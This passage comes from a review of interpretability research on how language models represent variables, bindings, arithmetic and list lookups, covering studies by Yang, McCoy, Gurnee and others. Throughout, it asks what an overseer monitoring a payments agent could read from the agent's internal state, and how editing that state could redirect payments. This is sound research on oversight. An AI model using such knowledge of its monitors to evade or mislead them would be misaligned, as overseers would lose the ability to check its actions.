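| Different rule | ilege, iac, iac | yi, ptest, ptest | ixe, ks | B | ks |
| Last line swapped | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ixe, ks | A | ixe |

The prompt with the different rule has the same answer as the original, and its complete lines end with the same tokens. Copying a head's output from that prompt into the original should make no difference if the head carries only tokens. If the head carries the variable, copying its output should change A to B, and the model should then answer "ixe". The prompt with the swapped line has the same variable as the original, so only a head that carries the token should change the answer to "ixe".

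They measured the effect with the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. With z for the score in the original run and z* for the score after copying, the effect is

[z*(ixe) − z*(ks)] − [z(ixe) − z(ks)]

This is positive if copying moves the model towards the predicted answer.

The results matched the proposal. Copying changed the variable in the early layers at the end of each complete line. At the end of the prompt, it changed the variable in the middle layers and the token in later layers. Only a small share of the model's 5,120 attention heads had a clear effect. The heads also took their information from the expected places. For example, the symbol abstraction heads linked the third item to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB.

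Copying can activate a pathway that a model doesn't normally use, as critics of distributed alignment search objected. Yang and colleagues therefore also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. For each of the three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off random heads, or the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to lower the probability as much. The model therefore needs the heads with the largest effects in normal operation.

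### How abstract the variables are

A variable in a conventional program keeps the same name whatever its value, and the model's variables nearly do too. Yang and colleagues predicted how similar a head's outputs would be across prompts, first if they carried only the variable and then if they carried only the token, and correlated each prediction with the observed similarities. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation was 0.69 with the variable prediction and 0.03 with the token prediction. For symbol abstraction heads, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.24, so their outputs still contain some information about which token the model has marked.

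The variable may nonetheless occupy a separate part of the output. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell A from B and tried it on prompts made of entirely different tokens. The probe was right more than 98% of the time for both kinds of head. Since these heads also control the answer, this is good evidence that the model encodes the variable consistently and uses it.

The pattern for variables was weaker when the model made mistakes. In symbolic induction heads, the pattern's correlation with the observed similarities was 0.63 for correct answers and 0.49 for wrong ones. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably implements the three-stage process only approximately. In the later version, they treat this as an open question.

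### Other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues tested only one model for the first version, but 13 models from four families for the later one. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models were almost perfect when given ten complete lines, and all of them had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, did badly at the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may appear only above a certain model size or amount of training data. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion weights and the smallest Gemma model has 2 billion.

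The experiments also tested Llama on two harder kinds of problem. In one, the model had to change the last letter of a group to the next one in the alphabet, such as "i j k" to "i j l", or change the first letter to the one before it in the alphabet. In the other, it had to complete pairs of words with the same meaning or with opposite meanings. The same three stages appeared in both, but often in different heads. Heads that mattered for ABA also tended to matter for ABB. But for the word pairs, the effects of symbolic induction heads had a correlation of −0.63 between synonyms and antonyms, so heads important for one tended to be unimportant for the other.

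The model therefore has no single mechanism for applying rules, though it handles different rules in a similar way. An overseer who found the attention heads that carry the variable for the recipient in English messages couldn't assume that the same heads carry it when the agent reads a spreadsheet.

The mechanism can also be present in a model that performs badly. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the prompt. Individual heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Copying activations between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. For the induction stage, copying worked even between prompts that had no tokens in common. An overseer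 who tested only how these models behaved on prompts with few examples would have concluded that they lacked the mechanism.

### Keeping track of who has what

The three-stage account assumes that the model can connect the variable A with the token "ks". Yang and colleagues did not test how it does this. They relied on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who proposed in 2023 that language models use binding IDs, which are vectors that mark items as belonging together. Suppose the model reads that Ann banks in Leeds and Bill banks in York. It would add one binding ID to its vectors for "Ann" and "Leeds", and a different one to its vectors for "Bill" and "York". To find out where Bill banks, it would look for the place with Bill's binding ID.

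Addition is enough here because the tag only has to record which tokens belong together. Yang and colleagues point out that the mechanism depends on the model having a separate vector for each token. When a single vector has to hold the whole sentence, addition fails for "cats chase dogs".

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a more elaborate version for stories in which characters act without knowing what the others do. Suppose Ann fills a jar with sugar and Bill fills a bottle with milk. In the proposed algorithm, the model labels each character, object and content by order of appearance, and stores "first character" and "first object" together with "first content". When asked what Ann believes is in the jar, the model makes new copies of the labels for Ann and the jar, uses them to find the stored group, and retrieves "first content". It then uses that label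 to retrieve the word "sugar". The paper calls each of these two retrievals a lookback. Its experiments compare the algorithm's variables with representations inside a transformer.

If a payments agent worked like this, an overseer who found its recipient variable might read the pointer "third person mentioned" instead of the name "Carol", and would have to follow the pointer to learn the name. Overwriting the pointer could redirect the money to Ann or Bill, who also appear in the message, but not to someone who doesn't appear in it.

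### Replacing a network's state with a formula

The experiments on attention heads show how information moves but don't fully describe any vector. McCoy and colleagues sought a complete description with a method called DISCOVER, which tests whether a formula based on tensor products can replace a network's own representations.

McCoy and colleagues first explain it on a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, such as Q M Z to Z M Q. The network's encoder turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list using only this vector. They trained ten such networks, and all ten reversed every new list in the test set.

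To apply the method, the researchers guess what the fillers and roles are. The fillers here are the letters, and the roles might be their positions in the list. The formula for the encoder's vector is

E ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where the sum is the tensor product representation, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift it to fit the network's own coordinates. The researchers adjust the vectors for letters and roles, together with W and b, until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's. They then discard the encoder, give the decoder the formula's output, and count how often it still writes the whole list correctly.

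The decoder's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of roles. When each role combined the letter's position from the left with its position from the right, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. Positions from the right alone worked nearly as well, but positions from the left alone worked badly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first. When all letters had the same role, the formula contained no information about order, and the decoder failed.

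The failures matter because they show that the formula can't imitate just any network. With positions from the left as roles, for instance, the codes have to satisfy

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z)

Most ways of turning lists into vectors don't have this property. This formula is far more restricted than the translation maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which can be arbitrarily complicated. Roles based on a letter's neighbours fitted worse than the combined positions, even though they gave the formula more numbers to adjust, with 729 role vectors instead of 21.

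McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four types of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from the two ends. With the combined positions, average accuracy was at least 97.3% in every case. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on the original order. On this task, the formula without positions worked fairly well, which suggests that the networks represent order mainly when the task requires it.

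Even a perfect score doesn't identify the roles uniquely. The combined positions contain all the information in positions from the left, so they would also fit a network that used only positions from the left. McCoy and colleagues note that a good fit shows the formula captures the information the decoder needs, but the network may not distinguish everything the formula distinguishes.

### Seven language models

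A language model has no single vector that must hold the whole input. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked at the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, where a model could collect information about what came before. They tested seven open models with 1.5 billion to 27 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

To check that the full stop's vector contains this information, they first trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector alone. The decoder was always right for short sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Its accuracy was usually above 85% for lists of three to five nouns, and above 50% for longer sentences of varying structure. A reconstruction counted as right only if it matched the text word for word.

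McCoy and colleagues then gave the decoders vectors computed from the formula. The decoders still made no mistakes on the short sentences when the roles were subject, verb and object. On lists, when each role was an item's position counted from both ends, they did about as well as they had with the model's own vectors.

For the longer sentences, roles based on position in the word order worked much better than the grammatical roles a linguist would probably expect, such as "adjective describing the subject". This was true even when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence. An overseer who searched the full stop's vector for grammatical roles would have found a poor match, even though the vector had a clear structure based on word position.

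The decoders were new networks, so this experiment doesn't show whether the language models use the structure. To test that, McCoy and colleagues had to let the models produce the answers themselves.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

The experiments tested GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks. Three were solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, drawing conclusions from two premises, and predicting the output of short Python programs. The other three were rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense, and as questions. The model's own accuracy was 76% on drawing conclusions, 94% on the passive, and above 96% on each of the other four.

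This time, McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors with the formula's at every token in the variable part of the prompt, in all 25 layers. They kept the model's own vectors only for text that was the same in every prompt, such as the instructions. The model then had to produce its answer from the formula's vectors.

In the best version of the formula, each token's vector has a term for that token and for each token before it. Each term's role combines the position of its word with the position of the current word. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" has terms for "the" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun, and "helped" itself. Each role also indicates that the current word is the verb.

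The model did almost as well with these vectors as with its own, with the largest gap, 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Versions of the formula did worse if they stored only the current token in each vector or used general positions instead of roles designed for the task. McCoy and colleagues conclude that each vector combines several pieces of information and that their roles reflect the structure of the task.

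The formula represents the question but has no separate term for an intermediate result such as −6 × 3. The model still has to work out the answer. If the same method worked on a payments agent, it might show how the agent represents "send Carol the money" without showing how the agent decides whether to obey.

### Editing one part of the structure

If the formula describes the model correctly, researchers should be able to change one part of a sentence by subtracting one term and adding another. Suppose the model has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. To move the adjective, McCoy and colleagues change each affected vector h to

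h_new = h − W(f(polite) ⊗ r(object adjective)) + W(f(polite) ⊗ r(subject adjective))

The model should then write "The polite economists stop the tourists". The actual roles also include the position of the current token, so the edit differs slightly from one vector to the next. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject in this way succeeded 98.0% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, each on 100 examples, and 90.3% of the edits succeeded on average. Some edits changed a filler. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, replacing 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In the Python task, changing which function a program calls worked 95% of the time, and changing which variable it passes to the function worked 96% of the time. Other edits changed the structure:

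| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

Most of the edits that McCoy and colleagues single out did better than the average, so the remaining ones must have done worse.

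The researchers calculate these edits from the formula, so they don't need a second run that contains the desired value, as they would for interchange interventions. This is closer to what Wentworth's plan requires. But they still need enough examples to fit a vector for every filler and role they want to use, and they have done this only for words, numbers and pieces of code.

The edits also showed where the model stores different kinds of information. When McCoy and colleagues changed a word's identity, editing the vectors at that word was almost enough. When they changed its role, the success rate dropped substantially unless they also edited the vectors of later tokens. In a payments message, replacing "Carol" with "Bill" might therefore require editing only the vectors at that name, while changing Carol from the recipient to the sender would also require editing the vectors of later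 tokens.

### Grammar or word order

An edit that seems to change a word's grammatical role might only move it to another place in the word order. To tell these apart, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which the same movement has different grammatical effects. Take these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

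In both sentences, they moved "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, so that it described the librarian. But the librarian is the object in the first sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the second. If the edits changed only word order, the edit designed for one sentence should also work on the other.

With prepositional phrases, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time, and the wrong edit, designed for the other sentence, worked at most 7% of the time. The difference was less clear with relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", because the right edit worked at least 98% of the time but the wrong one worked up to 61% of the time. Grammatical structure clearly affects whether these edits work, though the model's representations of some sentences seem to mix it with word order.

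### Pairs that the formula had never seen

The formula might still amount to a collection of unrelated vectors, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object", which would leave systematicity unexplained. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs of fillers and roles out of the data used to fit the formula. For example, the data included no list with C in third place, although it included lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place. The formula should still predict the network's vector for C in third place if the network combines letters and positions in a consistent way, but it would have no basis for a prediction if the network uses an unrelated vector for every pair.

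They compared the results with a demanding baseline: random guessing by someone who knows which letters are left over, but not where they go. If a list contains three pairs that the formula hasn't seen, the leftover letters can be arranged in six ways, so a guess has a one in six chance of being right. With n such pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

The formula beat this baseline for almost all the networks that process letters and for all seven language models. It also beat the baseline on five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS, all except arithmetic. In the runs that McCoy and colleagues used to tune the method, with two unseen pairs per example, the formula gave the right answer 43% of the time in arithmetic, below the baseline of 50%. It was right 94% of the time for drawing conclusions from premises, and practically always for the other four tasks.

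They don't explain the exception. The model may represent numbers in a way that depends on their place in the problem, or the method may have had too few digits to work with, since it left three of the nine non-zero digits out of each place, whereas the language tasks had dozens of nouns. Either way, the high success rate of edits in arithmetic doesn't show that the model represents numbers as separate fillers in reusable roles.

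Fitting the formula also required some care, because if the vectors for fillers and roles are long enough, the formula can learn a separate code for every pair and then fail on new ones. McCoy and colleagues added a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary. For the full stops of three language models, with five unseen pairs per example, the penalty raised accuracy from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The penalty can't create regularity that a network lacks. In networks they built by hand with unrelated codes for different pairs, the formula failed on unseen pairs.

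The formula was fitted without these pairs, but the networks were trained on them. The test therefore shows that the networks' codes are systematic, but not whether the networks behave systematically on combinations they were not trained on.

### Why the idealised code worked better

For the longer sentences, the decoders made fewer mistakes with the formula's vectors than with the language model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, a decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's vectors and 96% from the formula's. This seems strange at first, because McCoy and colleagues trained the decoder on the model's vectors and fitted the formula only to imitate them.

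Their explanation is that the model's vectors have an imperfect symbolic structure. The decoder learns to rely on this structure because it is the most useful regularity in the data, but the imperfections still cause errors. The formula reproduces the structure without the imperfections, so its vectors are easier to decode.

McCoy and colleagues take this as support for limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems but only approximate them in practice. The decoder couldn't have learned to depend on symbolic structure if the vectors had none, and cleaning up that structure wouldn't help if it were already exact. They argue similarly from the edits, whose 90.3% success rate is too high for a model that doesn't use these symbols and too low for one that processes them exactly as a conventional program would.

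The argument against eliminativism is strong, since the structure that McCoy and colleagues found predicts what the model does when they change it. The argument against implementationalism is weaker. The formula starts from the actual sentence, so it can restore a word that the full stop's vector has partly lost. The model can also use the vectors of the individual words, which may be more exact. Some edits may also have failed because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly, so a defender of exact symbols could say that they have not yet found the right ones.

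McCoy and colleagues think the imperfections may help the model combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of ordinary language, although they could also be random noise. If they do help, an overseer who reads only the symbolic part would miss something that influences the model's behaviour.

### What the researchers had to supply

For each task, McCoy and colleagues had to write a procedure that assigns every token a role. For arithmetic, a role could be as specific as "second number, negative, after a plus sign". In 2020, some of the same researchers published an earlier version of the method that learned the roles automatically in a smaller network. McCoy and colleagues chose not to learn the roles this time because they wanted to study how models represent structure without also having to discover what the structure is. An overseer usually has to discover the structure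 as well as work out how the model represents it.

The inputs were also narrow. Every arithmetic problem had three whole numbers between −9 and 9, one multiplication and one addition. Every program defined two functions, called "change" and "alter", and two lists, called "x" and "y". The tests on unseen pairs used even stricter templates, and Yang and colleagues' main task had only two rules. McCoy and colleagues point out that a short conventional program could solve any of the six tasks perfectly. But most uses of language also involve patterns that nobody can state as exact rules. Even on these narrow tasks, analysing GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips.

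The formula also doesn't show how the model computes its vectors. Several other schemes for binding fillers to roles are special cases of the formula, so a good fit can't show which of them the model uses. McCoy and colleagues assumed the same fillers and roles in every layer, although they think the layers probably differ. Yang and colleagues traced a process from layer to layer, but they took the binding step for granted. Neither group has explained, for the same task, both how a model represents its input and how it computes an answer from that representation.

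## Large models that mix rules, heuristics and continuous geometry

Researchers have come closer with arithmetic than with any other task to explaining both how a large model represents its input and how it computes an answer, but they have proposed several explanations. One is that language models add numbers using thousands of narrow rules of thumb. Another is that they rotate points on circles, as small networks do when they learn modular addition. Following a single sum through both accounts resolves some of the disagreement, but no single algorithm yet explains everything these models do in arithmetic.

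### Thousands of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four language models with 6 billion to 70 billion weights on problems such as 226 − 68. They identified the neurons that most affected the answer and plotted which problems activated each one. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer, although no single neuron picks it out.

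Nikankin and colleagues called this mechanism a bag of heuristics. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and an automatic test matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one type, accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because each answer depends on several types of rule. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more.

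These neurons clearly matter, but their labels are less certain. The test assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covers, and the researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people recognise. They also could not predict errors by counting rules. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support.

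### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They found that each number from 0 to 99 lies approximately on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's place on the 10-number circle depends only on its last digit. They proposed that the models add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, which is the Clock algorithm from small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

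| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

As in the small networks, using several circles protects against small errors. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, but they are on opposite sides of the smallest, which separates odd numbers from even ones.

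To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted a vector for the right one. The score of the right answer rose by 8.34 with the model's own vector, by 7.21 with a point on the fitted helix, and by only 3.09 with a polynomial that had the same number of terms. They also found that attention heads bring both numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

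Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one, which is the actual addition. When they replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas, the model kept about 75% of its performance with the real inputs. The helix also explained other tasks less well. For multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0, a purely statistical summary of the vectors did better than the helix. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use at once.

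### A rough total and an exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They replaced the model's neurons with a larger set of units called features, which are easier to interpret, and traced how the features influence each other. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway combines approximate values to get something near 92. Another has a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5. Together, the pathways lead to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

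The last-digit feature works like one entry in a lookup table, but a table for last digits needs only 55 entries to cover every pair of digits. The model also uses this entry in very different settings, such as completing the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and the same feature helped produce 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998.

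They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are the successes. Even in those cases, the method captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The two explanations of 36 + 59 largely describe the same computation. The last-digit feature gives the same information as the 10-number circle, and the rough pathway estimates the sum, as the line and the 100-number circle can when the angles are slightly off. A heuristic can also be part of a rotation. For example, a neuron that responds to odd sums contributes to the position on the smallest circle, although it looks like an isolated heuristic.

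Researchers still dispute whether the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues described the heuristics as unrelated and considered the circles only part of a more complex mechanism. The best evidence that the neurons do work together comes from questions about the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model's vectors for the months form a circle, so it could answer by rotation. August is at 240° and six months are 180°, which add up to 420°. That is the same as 60°, which is February. The model could also convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

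The model uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of its state from 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, it answered "February" about as reliably as it answers normal questions about months. When they copied the state from a question about August into an unrelated sum, the model gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by a hundred, such as 114 instead of 14. It never answered with a month. The addition takes place in layer 18, before a circle of months first appears at the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25.

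In layer 18, 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) do most of the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each circle, and the neurons in a group together indicate the right position on it. Two of the 28 deal with whether a sum is odd or even, and switching them off shifted the model towards neighbouring answers that were odd instead of even, or the reverse.

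So for addition in this model, the bag of heuristics is much more orderly than it first seemed. It is unclear whether the same is true of subtraction, multiplication and division, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied, because the helix is less well tested there. Feucht and colleagues had to make their edits to the circles ten times stronger than the model's own signal, which suggests that other parts of the model influence the answer too.

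The calendar result should worry anyone who hopes to interpret a model by looking for tidy shapes. If a payments agent had to work out when an invoice falls due, an overseer who found the circle of months could reasonably assume that the agent calculates with it, and would then monitor the wrong variable. An overseer who monitored the right one, the internal sum, could still miss errors. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of tests on such errors, its sum was correct (30 in this example). The mistake came in converting the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues haven't explained.

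### Three ways to find a name in a list

Models also combine methods when they look up who goes with what. The lookback experiments suggested that a model finds an item through its order of appearance, but they used stories with only a few characters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 clauses and found two more mechanisms. A short example shows how they separated the three:

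| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

To answer the second prompt, a model could store "clause 2" (the positional mechanism), "the clause with Ann" (lexical), or a direct pointer to "pie" (reflexive). All three lead to "pie", so the answer alone doesn't show which mechanism the model uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore copied the model's state at the end of the second prompt into its run on the original prompt. There, clause 2 leads to "jam", the clause with Ann leads to "ale", and the pointer still leads to "pie".

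With 20 clauses, position determined the answer almost by itself near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from clauses close to the one it indicated. The other two mechanisms are more precise. If the question asks for the last item in a clause, the model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism. If it asks for the first, as in "Who loves tea?", the model relies on the reflexive one, because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the vector at "Tim" can't record that "tea" comes next.

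A direct pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied in a state whose answer was "cod", a word not in the original prompt. The model didn't output "cod", which is what we would expect if the state held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the state one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, it did output "cod".

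They then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. If the mechanisms indicate clauses p, l and r, the score of clause i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w come from data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities. A rule that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely. But the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 runs for each combination of clauses, so the formula may predict individual answers less accurately.

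The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler to the text, the lexical mechanism weakened and positional information became very vague in the first half of the list. They suggest this may be why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long documents.

An overseer who tested a payments agent on messages with three names might conclude that the agent identifies the recipient by position. Editing the position variable would redirect those payments, but the same edit would often fail for the tenth entry in a batch of 20. A more reliable edit would have to change all three pointers together.

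### Different algorithms for different inputs

If 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the proposed algorithm could be mostly right, or it could be completely misleading but happen to fit many cases. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) looked for a way to make such results easier to interpret.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the network still held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only their total. In the layers between, several descriptions were partly right, including "it has added the first two numbers" and "it still holds the third number separately". The researchers concluded that the network reaches these stages at different layers for different inputs.

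They therefore assigned each input to the algorithm that described it best. Inputs that no algorithm fitted went to a trivial one, which says only that the network produces the right answer. The share of inputs with a real explanation is

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm) / (all inputs)

An explanation can cover every input badly or a few inputs perfectly, and combining algorithms improves the options between these extremes of strength (how many inputs are covered) and accuracy. In a second task, the network evaluated logical formulas with 64 possible inputs. One combination of algorithms explained 88% of the inputs with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, while each algorithm alone explained less than half. When the required accuracy was only 80%, single algorithms did just as well as combinations.

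Pîslar and colleagues sorted the inputs by testing pairs of them, which is possible when there are 64 or 1,000. An overseer needs to know whether an explanation holds for an input that nobody has tested. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) finds a set of inputs on which the explanation largely holds, then trains a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to it. Li and colleagues accept a set if at least 98% of its pairs pass interchange interventions in both directions. They build on an idea from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which looked for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm passes every interchange intervention.

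They tried this on the positional mechanism in a Gemma model, using inputs with ten clauses. Only 24% of all pairs passed. The method put most questions about the first three clauses and the last one in the well-explained set, and most questions about the other six outside it. This matches what Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by hand. A classifier given only the clause number selected new inputs on which the positional algorithm was 90% accurate. When the classifier used features of the model's internal activity instead, the algorithm was 98% accurate on the inputs it selected. An overseer could use such a classifier to learn when not to trust a reading of the recipient, at least for messages similar to those in the test.

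The method can also correct a wrong explanation. Li and colleagues trained a network to compute "(a and b) or c" and found a place in it that seemed to hold the final answer, with 78% accuracy. But this explanation worked mostly on inputs where "a and b" was false, which makes the final answer equal to c. The place therefore held c. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the whole formula and ruled out "(a or c) and (b or c)", even though it always gives the same result.

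A high score within a set can still mean very little. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that holds the language spoken in a city. Replacing the candidate's value gave the expected answer in only 14.3% of tests overall, but in about 98% of tests within the English-speaking cities and within the Spanish-speaking ones. Within each group, the replacement swaps a language for itself, so the answer shouldn't change. Li and colleagues concluded that they hadn't found a general variable for language. The method also requires someone to propose an algorithm first, and they have tried it mainly on algorithms with a single variable.

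### A count stored on a curve

Even a quantity that a model uses consistently need not be a discrete symbol. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Because the model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, it has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one example, the line had 42 characters, the limit was 50 and the next word needed ten, so the model started a new line.

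The model's average vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, not a straight line, even though a linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly. The curve fits almost entirely into six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model started a new line by moving its position on this curve to that of a different count. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

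The curve keeps 150 counts distinct using far fewer than 150 dimensions. On a straight line, the counts would be too close together to tell apart unless some values were enormous, and a separate dimension for each count would take up too much space. The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. An attention head rotates the curve for one relative to the curve for the other so that they match when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, because one head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17.

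The count is a variable, since later steps use it and changing it has the predicted effect. But nearby values overlap, and probes for the count are typically off by about five characters. Ten features can also describe the same curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. This looks more like a set of symbols, but usually two or three features are active at once, and the exact count depends on how strongly each is active. An overseer who treated each feature as a separate symbol would lose the exact count. Pushing the state along the probe's straight direction would probably move it off the curve, to a point that doesn't correspond to any count.

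Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress using probes and interventions, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They succeeded after tracing the features. They note that describing the geometry took researchers a lot of time and may not work for concepts that are harder to measure than a count.

### Whether a mixture is still a program

A defender of symbolic structure can reply that ordinary programs also mix methods. A program may use one procedure for short lists and another for long ones, and people can still read and edit it. The combined algorithms of Pîslar and colleagues have this form, with an "if" for each group of inputs. Converting August to 8, adding 6 and looking up month 14 is also a short program, even though the network does the addition with angles. Conventional programs calculate with continuous quantities too, so these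 are not an obstacle in themselves.

This reply is convincing when the mixture is small. The formula for retrieving items from a list has only 44 adjustable numbers for 20 clauses, and it predicts the model's average behaviour across 8,000 combinations. But the formula adds up competing signals, whereas an "if" selects one procedure. A proof about such a program would have to show that the right signal outweighs the others on every permitted input, which is unlikely to be true because position is vague in long lists.

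The reply is also trivially true if the mixture can grow without limit, because a lookup table with a separate rule for each input can describe any network perfectly. The measure of strength that Pîslar and colleagues use doesn't prevent this, because it counts the inputs explained but not the algorithms needed to explain them. For 3,200 arithmetic neurons with overlapping rules, a complete description might be too long for anyone to check. Such a collection of rules can sometimes be reduced to a much shorter description, as with the 28 neurons in Llama's layer 18, but nobody knows how often this is possible outside arithmetic.

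## Behavioural tests of systematic generalisation

Most experiments on internal variables test a network on inputs similar to those used to find the variables. An overseer also needs to know how a payments agent will handle messages unlike any it has seen, and the most direct way to find out is to send it some. Researchers have long tested networks on new combinations of familiar parts, often to see whether the networks meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

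### What a test of behaviour can establish

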